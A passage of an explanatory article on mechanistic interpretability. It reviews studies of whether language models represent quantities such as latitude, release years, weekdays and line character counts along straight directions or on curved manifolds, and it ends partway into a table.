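# When language models encode continuous quantities along straight lines and when on curves

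## What does it mean to encode a quantity along a line or on a curve?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At every token and every layer, the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation, which has to contain whatever the model has computed about the text so far. Some of this information is yes-or-no, such as whether the text is in French, and some is a quantity, such as how far north a city lies, when a song came out or how many characters the current line already contains. Researchers have found estimates of such quantities inside language models. As the quantity grows, the activation shifts in one fixed direction in some cases, and in others it moves around a circle, up a helix or along a more complicated curve.

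### Activations, probes and principal components

An activation is a vector, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In Llama 2, the family of models that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, examined, that space has 4,096 dimensions in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers work by addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step from one layer to the next as

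new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms what is already at the token. The model adds both outputs to a running total called the residual stream. To use an estimate of latitude, a later layer has to separate it from everything else in that total.

The usual tool for finding such an estimate is a linear probe. A researcher feeds the model some thousands of city names with known latitudes, records the activation h for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes as close as possible to the true latitude. The product w·h measures how far h reaches along the direction w, so the probe sees position along that one direction and is blind to all others. With thousands of weights it can also memorise, which is why Gurnee and Tegmark penalised large weights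 and scored the probe on names it had not seen. The score is

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the quantity)

A perfect probe gets 1, and guessing the average every time gets 0.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds, without using labels, the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often average the activations for each value of a quantity, run PCA on the averages and plot the first two or three components to see what shape the averages form.

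### The numbers 0 to 9, stored three ways

Suppose a model has to store a whole number n from 0 to 9. It could place the numbers along a line, at 0, 1, 2 and so on. It could space them evenly round a circle, 36 degrees apart. Or it could use the circle and raise each number a little above the one before, which gives one turn of a helix. With a radius of 1.62, neighbours on the circle are one unit apart, as they are on the line, and the three layouts compare like this:

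| Encoding | Coordinates of n | Distance 0 to 1 | Distance 0 to 5 | Distance 0 to 9 | R² of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | n | 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Circle | 1.62 cos(36°n), 1.62 sin(36°n) | 1 | 3.24 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Helix | the circle's two, plus 0.3n | 1.04 | 3.57 | 2.88 | 1 |

When a model encodes each number n as a point on a straight line, the distance between two points in its activation space equals the difference between their numbers, and a linear probe along the line recovers n exactly.

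On the circle, 9 is as close to 0 as 1 is, which suits a last digit or a day of the week but would be odd for an amount. A linear probe recovers n poorly because projecting the circle onto a straight line sends points from opposite sides to the same position. The best linear probe predicts 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and 1.9 for both 1 and 3. However, one probe can recover the cosine of the angle exactly and another the sine, and together these determine the angle and hence n. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found such circles for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

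A probe's R² cannot distinguish the helix from the line. A probe along the helix's axis reads the height and divides by 0.3 to get n exactly, so its R² is 1, the same as for the line. Yet the step from 0 to 1 runs mostly sideways, at about 73 degrees to the axis. The direction in which a probe reads a quantity can therefore differ from the direction in which the activation moves as the quantity changes. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, where they note that the two directions follow different rules when the coordinates change. For example, doubling the scale of one coordinate doubles every step along it but halves the weight the probe needs on it.

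Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a more elaborate helix to real activations for the numbers 0 to 99. It has one straight component, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100). A number's position therefore depends on its size, its last digit and whether it is even, among other things.

In all of these layouts, one coordinate, n, specifies where a point lies on the shape, but the shapes occupy different numbers of dimensions. The line occupies one, the circle two, and the simple helix three. Kantamneni and Tegmark's version of the helix uses nine functions of the number but occupies only eight dimensions, because one of those functions, a sine of period 2, is zero at every whole number. At the extreme, a model could give each of the ten numbers its own perpendicular axis, which would take ten dimensions and put every pair equally far apart, so 3 would be no nearer to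 4 than to 9.

Counting the dimensions a curve occupies requires judging how many components to keep. In a PCA of the toy helix's ten points, the first two components hold 94 percent of the variance, so a researcher who stopped there would conclude that the curve lies in a plane. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, warned in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) against assuming that the components after the first few clean-looking ones are noise, because the small remainder may be what keeps the values the right distance apart.

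Researchers usually call such a curve a feature manifold, where a feature is any property of the input that the model represents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) concede that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition. Ten points alone do not make a curve, so Olah suggests looking for continuity. If the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a curve through the weekdays rather than seven separate features arranged in a ring.

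### Two meanings of "linear"

As a quantity grows, the average activation moves along a straight line if the encoding is linear in the geometric sense, and along a curve if it is curved. The literature also uses "linear" in another sense, and a good deal of the argument about curved features comes from confusing the two.

The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier systems assigned to single words, in which king minus man plus woman gives a vector near queen. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defined a representation as linear if features correspond to directions and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's value. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by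 the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Those papers do not all mean the same thing by it. The weekday circles refute the strong version, that every feature is a direction, but the weak version, that some features are, is hard to refute.

Olah was a co-author of the 2022 definition and two years later called it confusing, because it ran together two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematician's sense, which comes down to two properties:

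- Composition as addition: to represent two features at once, the model adds their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: to represent a feature more strongly, the model lengthens its vector.

A circle doesn't fit the claim about dimensions, but it can still have both properties. The model can add a weekday's vector to vectors for other features if the circle lies in dimensions nearly perpendicular to theirs, a condition that Olah notes is sufficient but not strictly necessary. The model can also shrink the weekday's vector towards zero, which weakens the feature without changing the day. Each point on the circle then defines a ray from the origin that acts like a one-dimensional feature for a single value, so a probe for "is it Tuesday?" can work well on a circle.

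Olah considers the mathematical property much more fundamental than the other. He thinks most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features turn out to need several dimensions. But if features don't follow the rules of addition and scaling, researchers would have to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret a model's weights.

### Length for intensity, angle for meaning

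In Olah's account, a longer vector means the same thing more strongly, so representing a different value requires a change of angle. An earlier toy model by Olah and Joshua Batson, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), gave each data point an angle, representing something like the orientation of a curve in an image, and a separate magnitude. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, interpret a real model the same way. They take the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate of a count and the vector's length as its confidence in that estimate. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, also associate meaning with angle. They argue that cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, can reflect how far apart two values are along the curve.

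If the numbers 0 to 9 lie on a single ray from the origin, every pair of numbers above zero has a cosine similarity of exactly 1, and the vector for 6 at half strength is identical to the vector for 3 at full strength. The circle avoids this ambiguity because a half-strength 6 sits at half the radius but still points at 216 degrees.

The distinction between the two senses of linear doesn't matter for a quantity like how angry a sentence sounds, because more anger is a stronger version of the same thing. But the year 1900 is not a stronger version of the year 1800. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call features for quantities like the year value-coding, as opposed to presence-coding features, which only indicate whether something is there. Scaling a value-coding feature produces a different value, so they suspect that such features conflict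 with mathematical linearity or are an exception to it. A latitude encoded along a straight axis would then be linear in the one-dimensional sense but not in Olah's preferred sense, which is roughly the reverse of the weekday circle.

Prieto and colleagues extend the complaint to circles, which they treat as two value-coding features, a cosine and a sine. Halving a cosine gives the cosine of a different angle. I think this is better treated as an open question about each model than as a contradiction of Olah, though it looks like one. If later layers respond to the angle, a shrunken 6 still represents 6, only more weakly, but if they respond to the raw coordinates, it may be meaningless.

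A single ray is also a difficult way to encode a number because the model rescales the whole activation to a standard length before a block reads the residual stream. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Track Your Tangent Space* that this step, together with the additive residual stream, gives the zero vector a special role. If an activation held only a number on a ray, rescaling would turn 3 and 6 into the same vector. In practice, the other features in the activation act as an offset, so changing the number still changes the activation's angle, but by uneven amounts. With a perpendicular offset of length 5, the step from 0 to 1 turns the activation by 11 degrees and the step from 8 to 9 by only 3. Gurnee and colleagues note that the rescaled ray can never sweep through more than 180 degrees, however far the original ray extends.

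### Latitude on a line, character counts on a curve

Researchers first reported straight lines, although all this might suggest that models would avoid them for quantities. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded in 2023 that Llama 2 represents latitude, longitude and dates linearly, "or at the very least" in a form that a linear probe can decode. Two years later, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, keeps track of its position in a line of text by encoding the character count on a rippling curve that spans several dimensions. A linear probe could read that count very accurately too. Latitude and a character count each need only one coordinate. Either models store the two differently, because of the quantities themselves or how they are used, or some of the reported lines are curves that researchers had examined only with probes.

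## Which quantities have been found on lines, and which on curves?

### Places and dates along straight directions

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six lists of names with known coordinates or dates and trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations at the last token of each name. The table shows the probes' scores for the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters), 60 percent of the way through its layers.

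| What the probe predicts | Range | Names in the list | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | The world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Latitude and longitude | United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Latitude and longitude | New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Death year of historical figures | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
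| Release date of songs, films and books | 1950 to 2020 | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date of New York Times headlines | 2010 to 2020 | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The score for New York is probably low because most of the schools, churches and bridges on that list are obscure, so the model learned little about them. The score for headlines rose from 0.564 in the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.746 in the largest, seemingly because larger models learn more.

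The evidence for linearity is in the last column. The nonlinear probe, a neural network with 256 neurons, can read a quantity off a curve. If Llama 2 stored latitude in a form that a linear probe misses, the nonlinear probe should have scored much higher, but its largest gain was 0.015. However, it scored lower than the linear probe on three of the six lists. A more flexible probe can only do that by overfitting or training badly, so it could have missed a real gain. The nonlinear probe would also show no gain if the quantity lay on a helix, because a linear probe can read a helix perfectly. The result is therefore evidence against a shape like a bare circle, but many other curves remain possible.

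Gurnee and Tegmark also considered that the model might not represent latitude, and might instead have a separate yes-or-no direction for each country. A probe could then weight each of those directions by the country's latitude and place every city at the centre of its country. They tested this by training probes with whole countries, states, centuries or decades left out. They measured error as the share of names whose predictions landed closer to the true position than the prediction for the right name did, so guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out a country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164, while leaving out a century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Dates therefore look more like positions on one continuous scale than places do,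 and the country-by-country explanation may still be partly right for places. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and describes each place as a combination of the nearest ones, which would differ from a plain latitude axis.

They also found that the model uses at least some of this information. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates, and fixing its output at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book.

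### How many dimensions do these quantities take up?

When Gurnee and Tegmark restricted their probes to the largest principal components, they needed far more than the one dimension of a straight line. Heinzerling and Inui (2024) put the number at 50 to 100 in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. The number is high mainly because PCA picks up variation whatever its cause, and the first several components mostly separated kinds of name, such as songs from films. The probe also ordered the names correctly with far fewer components than it needed to predict their values accurately, so the model's own scale seems to differ from degrees or calendar years.

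Heinzerling and Inui switched to partial least squares (PLS), a form of regression that looks for the directions along which the model's activations vary most closely with the quantity. They asked Llama 2 about 1,000 well-known people or places for each of six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. They predicted the model's own answer, right or wrong, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had predicted the true value. In the 13-billion-parameter model, R² reached at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it reached 0.43. Seven PLS components gave an R² of 0.91 for birth year. Across the models they tried, two or three dimensions were usually enough to reach 80 percent of the best score, and two to six were enough for 95 percent.

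Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge that this is still more than one component. Their results are therefore compatible with a gentle curve in a few dimensions, but they don't prove that the encoding bends. Even if birth year lay on a perfectly straight line, PLS might need extra components to cancel out other features that happen to vary along its first direction.

They then tested whether these directions affect the model's answers by adding multiples of a direction to the activations around the name. The unedited model correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Pushing the activations along the fifth PLS component moved the answer through 1929 and 1964 to 2012 in one direction, and to 1880 in the other. The rank correlation between the size of the push and the year was 0.98 for the fifth component and 0.91 for the first, even though the first was the best predictor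 of birth year. Some pushes along the first component towards earlier years produced 1619.

The answers rose in order, but often in jumps. For the German town of Zittau, the model's population estimate went from 40,000 to 10 million at the first step and eventually to 7.5 billion, the population of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui therefore call these encodings "monotonic", meaning that a larger push gives a larger answer. They don't claim that equal pushes have equal effects. Averaged over 100 test names, the rank correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude fits a line awkwardly because it wraps round at 180 degrees, but that break falls mostly in the Pacific, where there are few famous places, so a linear probe loses little accuracy.

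The pushes also changed answers to other questions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the property being targeted and 0.58 for other properties. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.65 and 0.53. Some overlap is reasonable, since a later birth year should mean a later death year. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the smaller model uses shared directions for "small" and "large", which it turns into a year or a population depending on the question. If so, some of what looks like a line for latitude or birth year may be a general scale from small to large.

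### A number line with uneven spacing

A straight line can also have uneven spacing. On a logarithmic line, the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues looked for this compression in six models in *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025). They gave each model a few equations in which a number equals itself, followed by a new number and an equals sign, and recorded the activation at the final equals sign. The numbers came from 1 to 20 and from narrow bands around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten.

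AlQuabeh and colleagues projected the activations onto their first principal component and measured how quickly the gaps between successive bands grew. On their index, a score of 10 means the numbers are evenly spaced, 1 means they follow a logarithmic scale, and anything below 1 means they are compressed even more than that. They also computed PLS projections, using the true numbers as targets.

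| Model | Order kept (rank correlation), PCA | Spacing index, PCA | Spacing index, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

In five of the six models, the first component is a well-ordered number line with spacing that is close to logarithmic or more compressed. In Llama 3.1 8B, it barely forms a number line. A score of 1.33 is far below the 10 that even spacing would give, although AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the higher scores as approaching even spacing.

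The difference between PCA and PLS matters more for whether the numbers lie on a line or a curve. Mistral's spacing looks logarithmic under PCA and roughly even under PLS, although the PLS figure is very uncertain (standard deviation 8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that PLS distorts the spacing because it is fitted to the true numbers. But if the average activations lay on one straight line with logarithmic spacing, every projection of that line would have logarithmic spacing too. A probe can only find a more even spacing if the averages also move in another direction as the numbers grow, so that their path bends. The two methods were scored at different layers, Mistral's third and seventh, so this is only a hint of a curve.

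Length is a possible confound, since larger numbers are also longer strings. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random letter strings of matching lengths. In GPT-2 Large the strings were hardly in order (rank correlation 0.11), which suggests the model represents the size of the numbers. In Pythia the strings had a rank correlation of 0.89 and a spacing index of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers, so Pythia's compressed number line may largely reflect length.

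Other researchers had used linear probes and concluded that models encode numbers on an ordinary, uncompressed scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that this finding is compatible with a logarithmic scale, which is nearly straight over a short stretch, so a linear probe can succeed there. The study compared linear, logarithmic and power-law models of the geometry, and the plan was to test for leftover periodic structure only if these fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20. Every R² exceeded 0.68, so the study never ran that test. The fits do little to settle whether digits also lie on circles, as they do in the helix that some models use for addition, because an R² of 0.68 leaves almost a third of the variance unexplained.

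### A helix of positions in GPT-2

The best-known early curve was in GPT-2, a 2019 model that encodes each token's position in a text by adding a learned vector to the token's first activation. The small version has 1,024 of these vectors. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Adam Yedidia, 2023) plotted them along their three leading principal components and found a helix. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), which also credits earlier work by Scherlis in 2022, found a clear pattern in all 15 pairs of six components of GPT-2's activations. The position curve therefore fills more dimensions than a simple helix would.

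It is hard to know how far this applies to newer models. Many of them use rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens in the attention computation and add no position vector to the residual stream. The residual stream still contains some information about position. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes how to recover it in the Pythia models by feeding in random tokens, so that only position varies systematically, and averaging the activations at each position. In LLaMA, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry* found a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud of later ones, with no obvious helix.

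GPT-2's position vectors are also a special case because the model looks them up as fixed parameters, whereas it has to work out a release date or a character count from the text.

### Days, months and years on circles

The weekday circles are a better test, because weekdays are part of what a text means. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first reported them in a paper now titled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They searched for such shapes without specifying which quantities to look for. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. If a model stores something on a circle, the dictionary should contain several similar vectors pointing to different parts of it. So Engels and colleagues grouped similar vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA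 on the result.

They then gave each group a low score if some rotation split it into simpler features. These could be two independent quantities, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. The years also formed a circle in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, which set the radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

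Engels and colleagues showed that two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use the circles for weekdays and months. Both can often answer prompts like "Two days from Monday is". In an early layer, the researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. This shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They ran no such test for years. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

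The order of the weekdays round the circle is well supported, but it is less clear that the circle is continuous, with points that represent times between the days. On ordinary text, the weekday activations cluster at seven corners with gaps between them. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" did move the activation in Mistral towards the neighbouring day, which Engels and colleagues took as a sign of continuity. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the circle is continuous and tests another explanation, that the surrounding text shifts all seven days together. That shift could place an activation between Monday and Tuesday even if it doesn't represent a time between them. The study collected 49,678 web excerpts ending in a weekday and substituted all seven days into each one, keeping the earlier text the same, to separate a shift common to all the days from movement round the circle.

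### Third dimensions and open ends

A two-dimensional plot can hide part of a curve's shape. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's weekday and month activations on three principal components, where Engels and colleagues had shown two, and found that the circles also rise and fall along the third.

Modell and colleagues also re-examined the GPT-2 years, using the same layer and autoencoder method as Engels and colleagues. They describe a timeline that bends through several dimensions, where Engels and colleagues had seen a circle. To test the order, they linked each activation to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route along these links from 1900 to every other year. The order of the distances matched the order of the years almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. On a closed ring, 1999 would sit next to 1900 and the shortest route to the later years would run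 backwards, so the two orders could not match. The years therefore lie on an open curve that looks like a circle from one angle.

Recent years are further apart on the curve than earlier ones. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on a scale based on the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the distance from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times the distance from 1900 to 1909. AlQuabeh and colleagues found a similar kind of compression for plain numbers, but there the small values were further apart.

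Modell and colleagues reported two more curves, for colours and for dates within a year. They found these in the final output of an OpenAI model that turns a text into a single vector for use in search, not in the activations inside a chatbot. Both curves were loops, with colour names in the order of the colour wheel and dates in calendar order. Distance along the loop of dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, while the match for colours was weaker. To get these results, Modell and colleagues needed to keep only the first few principal components. They doubt that the discarded components are noise, because these often showed clear structure too.

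### Age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1

A loop is the natural shape for weekdays, months and hues because they repeat, but Bhalla and colleagues also found curves for age and temperature, which don't. They wrote template sentences, varied only the value in each, and ran PCA on the activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The values of age, temperature, weekday and colour each formed a smooth, curved shape, with similar values close together.

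Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as a second dimension. Modell and colleagues may have found only a loop because they had removed very bright and washed-out colours from their list.

To test whether the model uses these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues took the average activation for one value, such as Wednesday, and moved it gradually towards the average for the next. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly as the activation moved. This happened for weekdays, descriptions of temperature, and naming colours from their numerical codes.

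Their results for years suggest one source of the bending. When they trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer, some of the learned features were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others indicated the decade. A straight line doesn't group years by their last digit, because it places 1987 closer to 1986 and 1988 than to 1977 and 1997. If the model also needs to represent the last digit, the representations of years have to vary in another direction.

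### The same release dates, on a line and on a curve

Researchers have found years encoded on both straight lines and curves. Gurnee and Tegmark read release dates off a straight line in Llama 2, while Modell and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century on a curve in GPT-2. The two studies used different models, date ranges and methods, and any of these could explain the different results.

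Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removed most of these differences. He took 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States from Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, and ran them through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. An ordinary linear probe predicts only the year, but Modell's also searches for other smooth functions of the year that a weighted sum of the activation can predict. It finds the most predictable function first, then the most predictable one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the years lay on a straight line, the probe would find only one function, because every projection of a straight line gives the same function up to scale.

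Several functions of the year were predictable. The most predictable was almost exactly the year itself, which confirms Gurnee and Tegmark's result. By recombining the top five, Modell obtained functions that roughly pick out individual decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44. For places, the most predictable function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and many of the recombined functions picked out single states. This evidence suggests that release dates lie on a curve and places on a curved surface, in the same model that had provided the evidence for straight axes.

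Modell also added points from the fitted curve to the activations of 1,400 works and checked whether the model then gave a release year within two years of the target. The edited model did this more often than the unedited one, but only if he intervened before about layer 15. Because he compared it with the unedited model, the result doesn't show that following the curve works better than pushing along a straight direction.

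The method assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the year, which can't be quite true of songs and films, because the popularity of genres changes over time. A direction for disco would help to predict "released in the 1970s" even if the model's encoding of time were perfectly straight. Similarly, a model that encodes which state a town is in could produce the functions for states. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the same concern about countries.

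The studies that found lines differ from those that found curves more consistently in their tools and inputs than in the quantities they examined. Researchers found most of the straight lines by using supervised probes on facts that the model recalls about a named thing, such as a song's release date. They found most of the curves by using PCA, often after a sparse autoencoder had isolated the feature, on words that state the value directly, such as "Tuesday" or "1950". The choice of tool depends partly on the input. A researcher can average the activations for each day of the week and plot seven clean points, but songs differ in so many ways that release date barely shows in the first few principal components.

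| Quantity | Range | Model and method | Reported shape | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | World, United States, New York | Llama 2, linear probe | Straight axes | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Death year | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Llama 2, linear probe | Straight line | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Release date | 1950 to 2020 | Llama 2, linear probe | Straight line | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Birth year, population, elevation and others | Well-known people and places | Llama 2, PLS | Ordered directions, in two to six dimensions | Heinzerling and Inui |
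| Whole numbers | 1 to 20, and bands around powers of ten | Six models, PCA | Compressed line in five of the six | AlQuabeh and colleagues |
| Position in the text | 1,024 positions | GPT-2 small, PCA | Helix | *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* |
| Weekday and month | 7 and 12 values | GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, autoencoder and PCA | Circles | Engels and colleagues |
| Year | Twentieth century | GPT-2 small, autoencoder and PCA in two dimensions | Circle | Engels and colleagues |
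| Year | 1900 to 1999 | GPT-2 small, autoencoder and PCA in three dimensions | Open, bent curve | Modell and colleagues |
| Colour and date in the year | Colour wheel, one year | OpenAI text embeddings, PCA | Distorted loops | Modell and colleagues |
| Age and temperature | Open scales | Llama 3.1 8B, PCA | Smooth curves | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Release date | 1950 to 2020 | Llama 2 7B, probe for several functions of the year | Bent curve | Modell |
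| Location | Mainland United States | Llama 2 7B, probe for several functions of location | Bent sheet | Modell |

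## How does a language model represent the number of characters in a line?

The most thoroughly studied curved encoding is the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues traced it from the layers that compute the count to the layers that use it, so their results cover the curve's shape, how the model builds it and whether the model relies on it.

### Breaking lines at a fixed width

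Many emails, court rulings and source code files keep every line under a fixed width. To predict such text, a language model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a model receives only a sequence of token ID numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token contains.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' test prompts has a line width of 50 characters and ends with the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to 46 characters, so the model should continue the line. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the width of the earlier lines, the difference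 between the two, and the length of the word it is about to write.

For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed all the newlines from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width, using widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including those in the token itself.

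### A probe score of 0.985 on a twisting curve

A linear probe predicted the character count from the activations after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes for places and dates had scored lower, so judged by R², the character count would be a clear case of a linear encoding.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. It took six components to capture 95 percent of the variance. If the averages lay on a straight line, one component would capture all of it, apart from noise. Plotted on the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix, and on the next three they form a more complicated twist.

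If counts are distributed evenly from 1 to 150, a probe with an R² of 0.985 is still typically off by about five characters, which is the length of many words.

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve with the help of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They had started with linear probes but made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line width. The crosscoder had 10 million features. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, two of these features seemed to respond to the character count, one between about 35 and 55 characters and the other between about 45 and 65.

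Gurnee and colleagues then measured how the average activity of each feature in the dictionary varied with the character count, and found ten features with large, smooth variation. Each one rises and falls over its own stretch of the line and overlaps with its neighbours, so two are usually active at any given count. When they rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the averages of the rebuilt activations stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The ten features therefore act like markers along the curve, and the model represents the counts in between as blends of the nearest two or three.

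Features further along the line respond to wider ranges of character counts, so the model probably distinguishes 10 characters from 15 better than 110 from 115, as on AlQuabeh and colleagues' compressed number lines. Gurnee and colleagues compare this widening to how animal brains represent number, and the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

Crosscoder dictionaries of three different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, although a larger dictionary might have cut the curve into more and smaller pieces. This suggests that the ten features reflect how Haiku represents the count, not just the size of the dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line acts as a fixed point from which the ranges develop. Some features did split, however. Three cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at any line width,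 another is more active in wide lines, and the third is more active close to the end of the line.

### Similarity that falls and rises again

Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classification probe, which has a separate weight vector for each count from 1 to 150 and gives each count a probability. The probe's root mean squared error after layer 1 was 5 characters. They take this error as a sign that the model's own estimate is noisy at that stage, which fits the wide ranges of the ten features.

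Each weight vector responds most strongly at its own count. The response weakens at more distant counts, then rises again at counts further still, which produces a faint second band on either side of the main one. The average activations have the same pattern. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, more distant counts have vectors with negative cosine similarity, and at even greater distances the similarity is positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, a term from signal processing, and attribute it to squeezing a sharply bent curve into a few dimensions.

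Ringing is good evidence of a curve because a straight line can't produce it. As a point moves away from another along a straight line, the angle between their vectors never shrinks, so their cosine similarity can't rise again after falling. This argument doesn't depend on how many principal components a researcher keeps.

### Removing the count and replacing it

To test whether the model uses these dimensions, Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading principal components of the 150 averages from the activations in one early layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions. Removing the principal components strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline.

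Removing a feature to test what it does can mislead when a model stores other features in the same dimensions, because the removal damages those too. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less of a problem for the character count. Features can share dimensions with little interference if they are rarely active at the same time, but the character count is active almost everywhere, so other features are less likely to share its dimensions.

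They also changed the count in the aluminum prompt from 42 to a range of other values, c, by computing

new activation = old activation − average activation for 42 + average activation for c

They made this change in three adjacent early layers at the last token, "called", and set the count at "also" six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. The rest of the sentence is ten characters long, including the space and the full stop. A model that counted perfectly would therefore write "aluminum" for any c up to 40 and start a new line for any higher c.

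Gurnee and colleagues ran the test both with the whole average vectors and with only the parts inside the six-dimensional subspace. Those six dimensions were enough to change whether Haiku broke the line, which is strong evidence that the model reads the count from that subspace. Like Modell's test on release years, this test is weaker evidence that the bends matter, because neither compared the result with a push along a straight direction.

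### Shorter counts in the same model

The line-breaking task involves several other counts, which allows comparison of quantities with different ranges inside one model. At newline tokens, Haiku represents the width of the line that has just ended, using features much like those for the character count. About a third of the way through the model, other features respond to the number of characters remaining before the line is full. The embeddings, which are the vectors the model looks up for its input tokens, already contain the length of each token. At about 90 percent of the model's depth, the activations contain both the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token.

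| Count | Values | Vectors analysed | Result of PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
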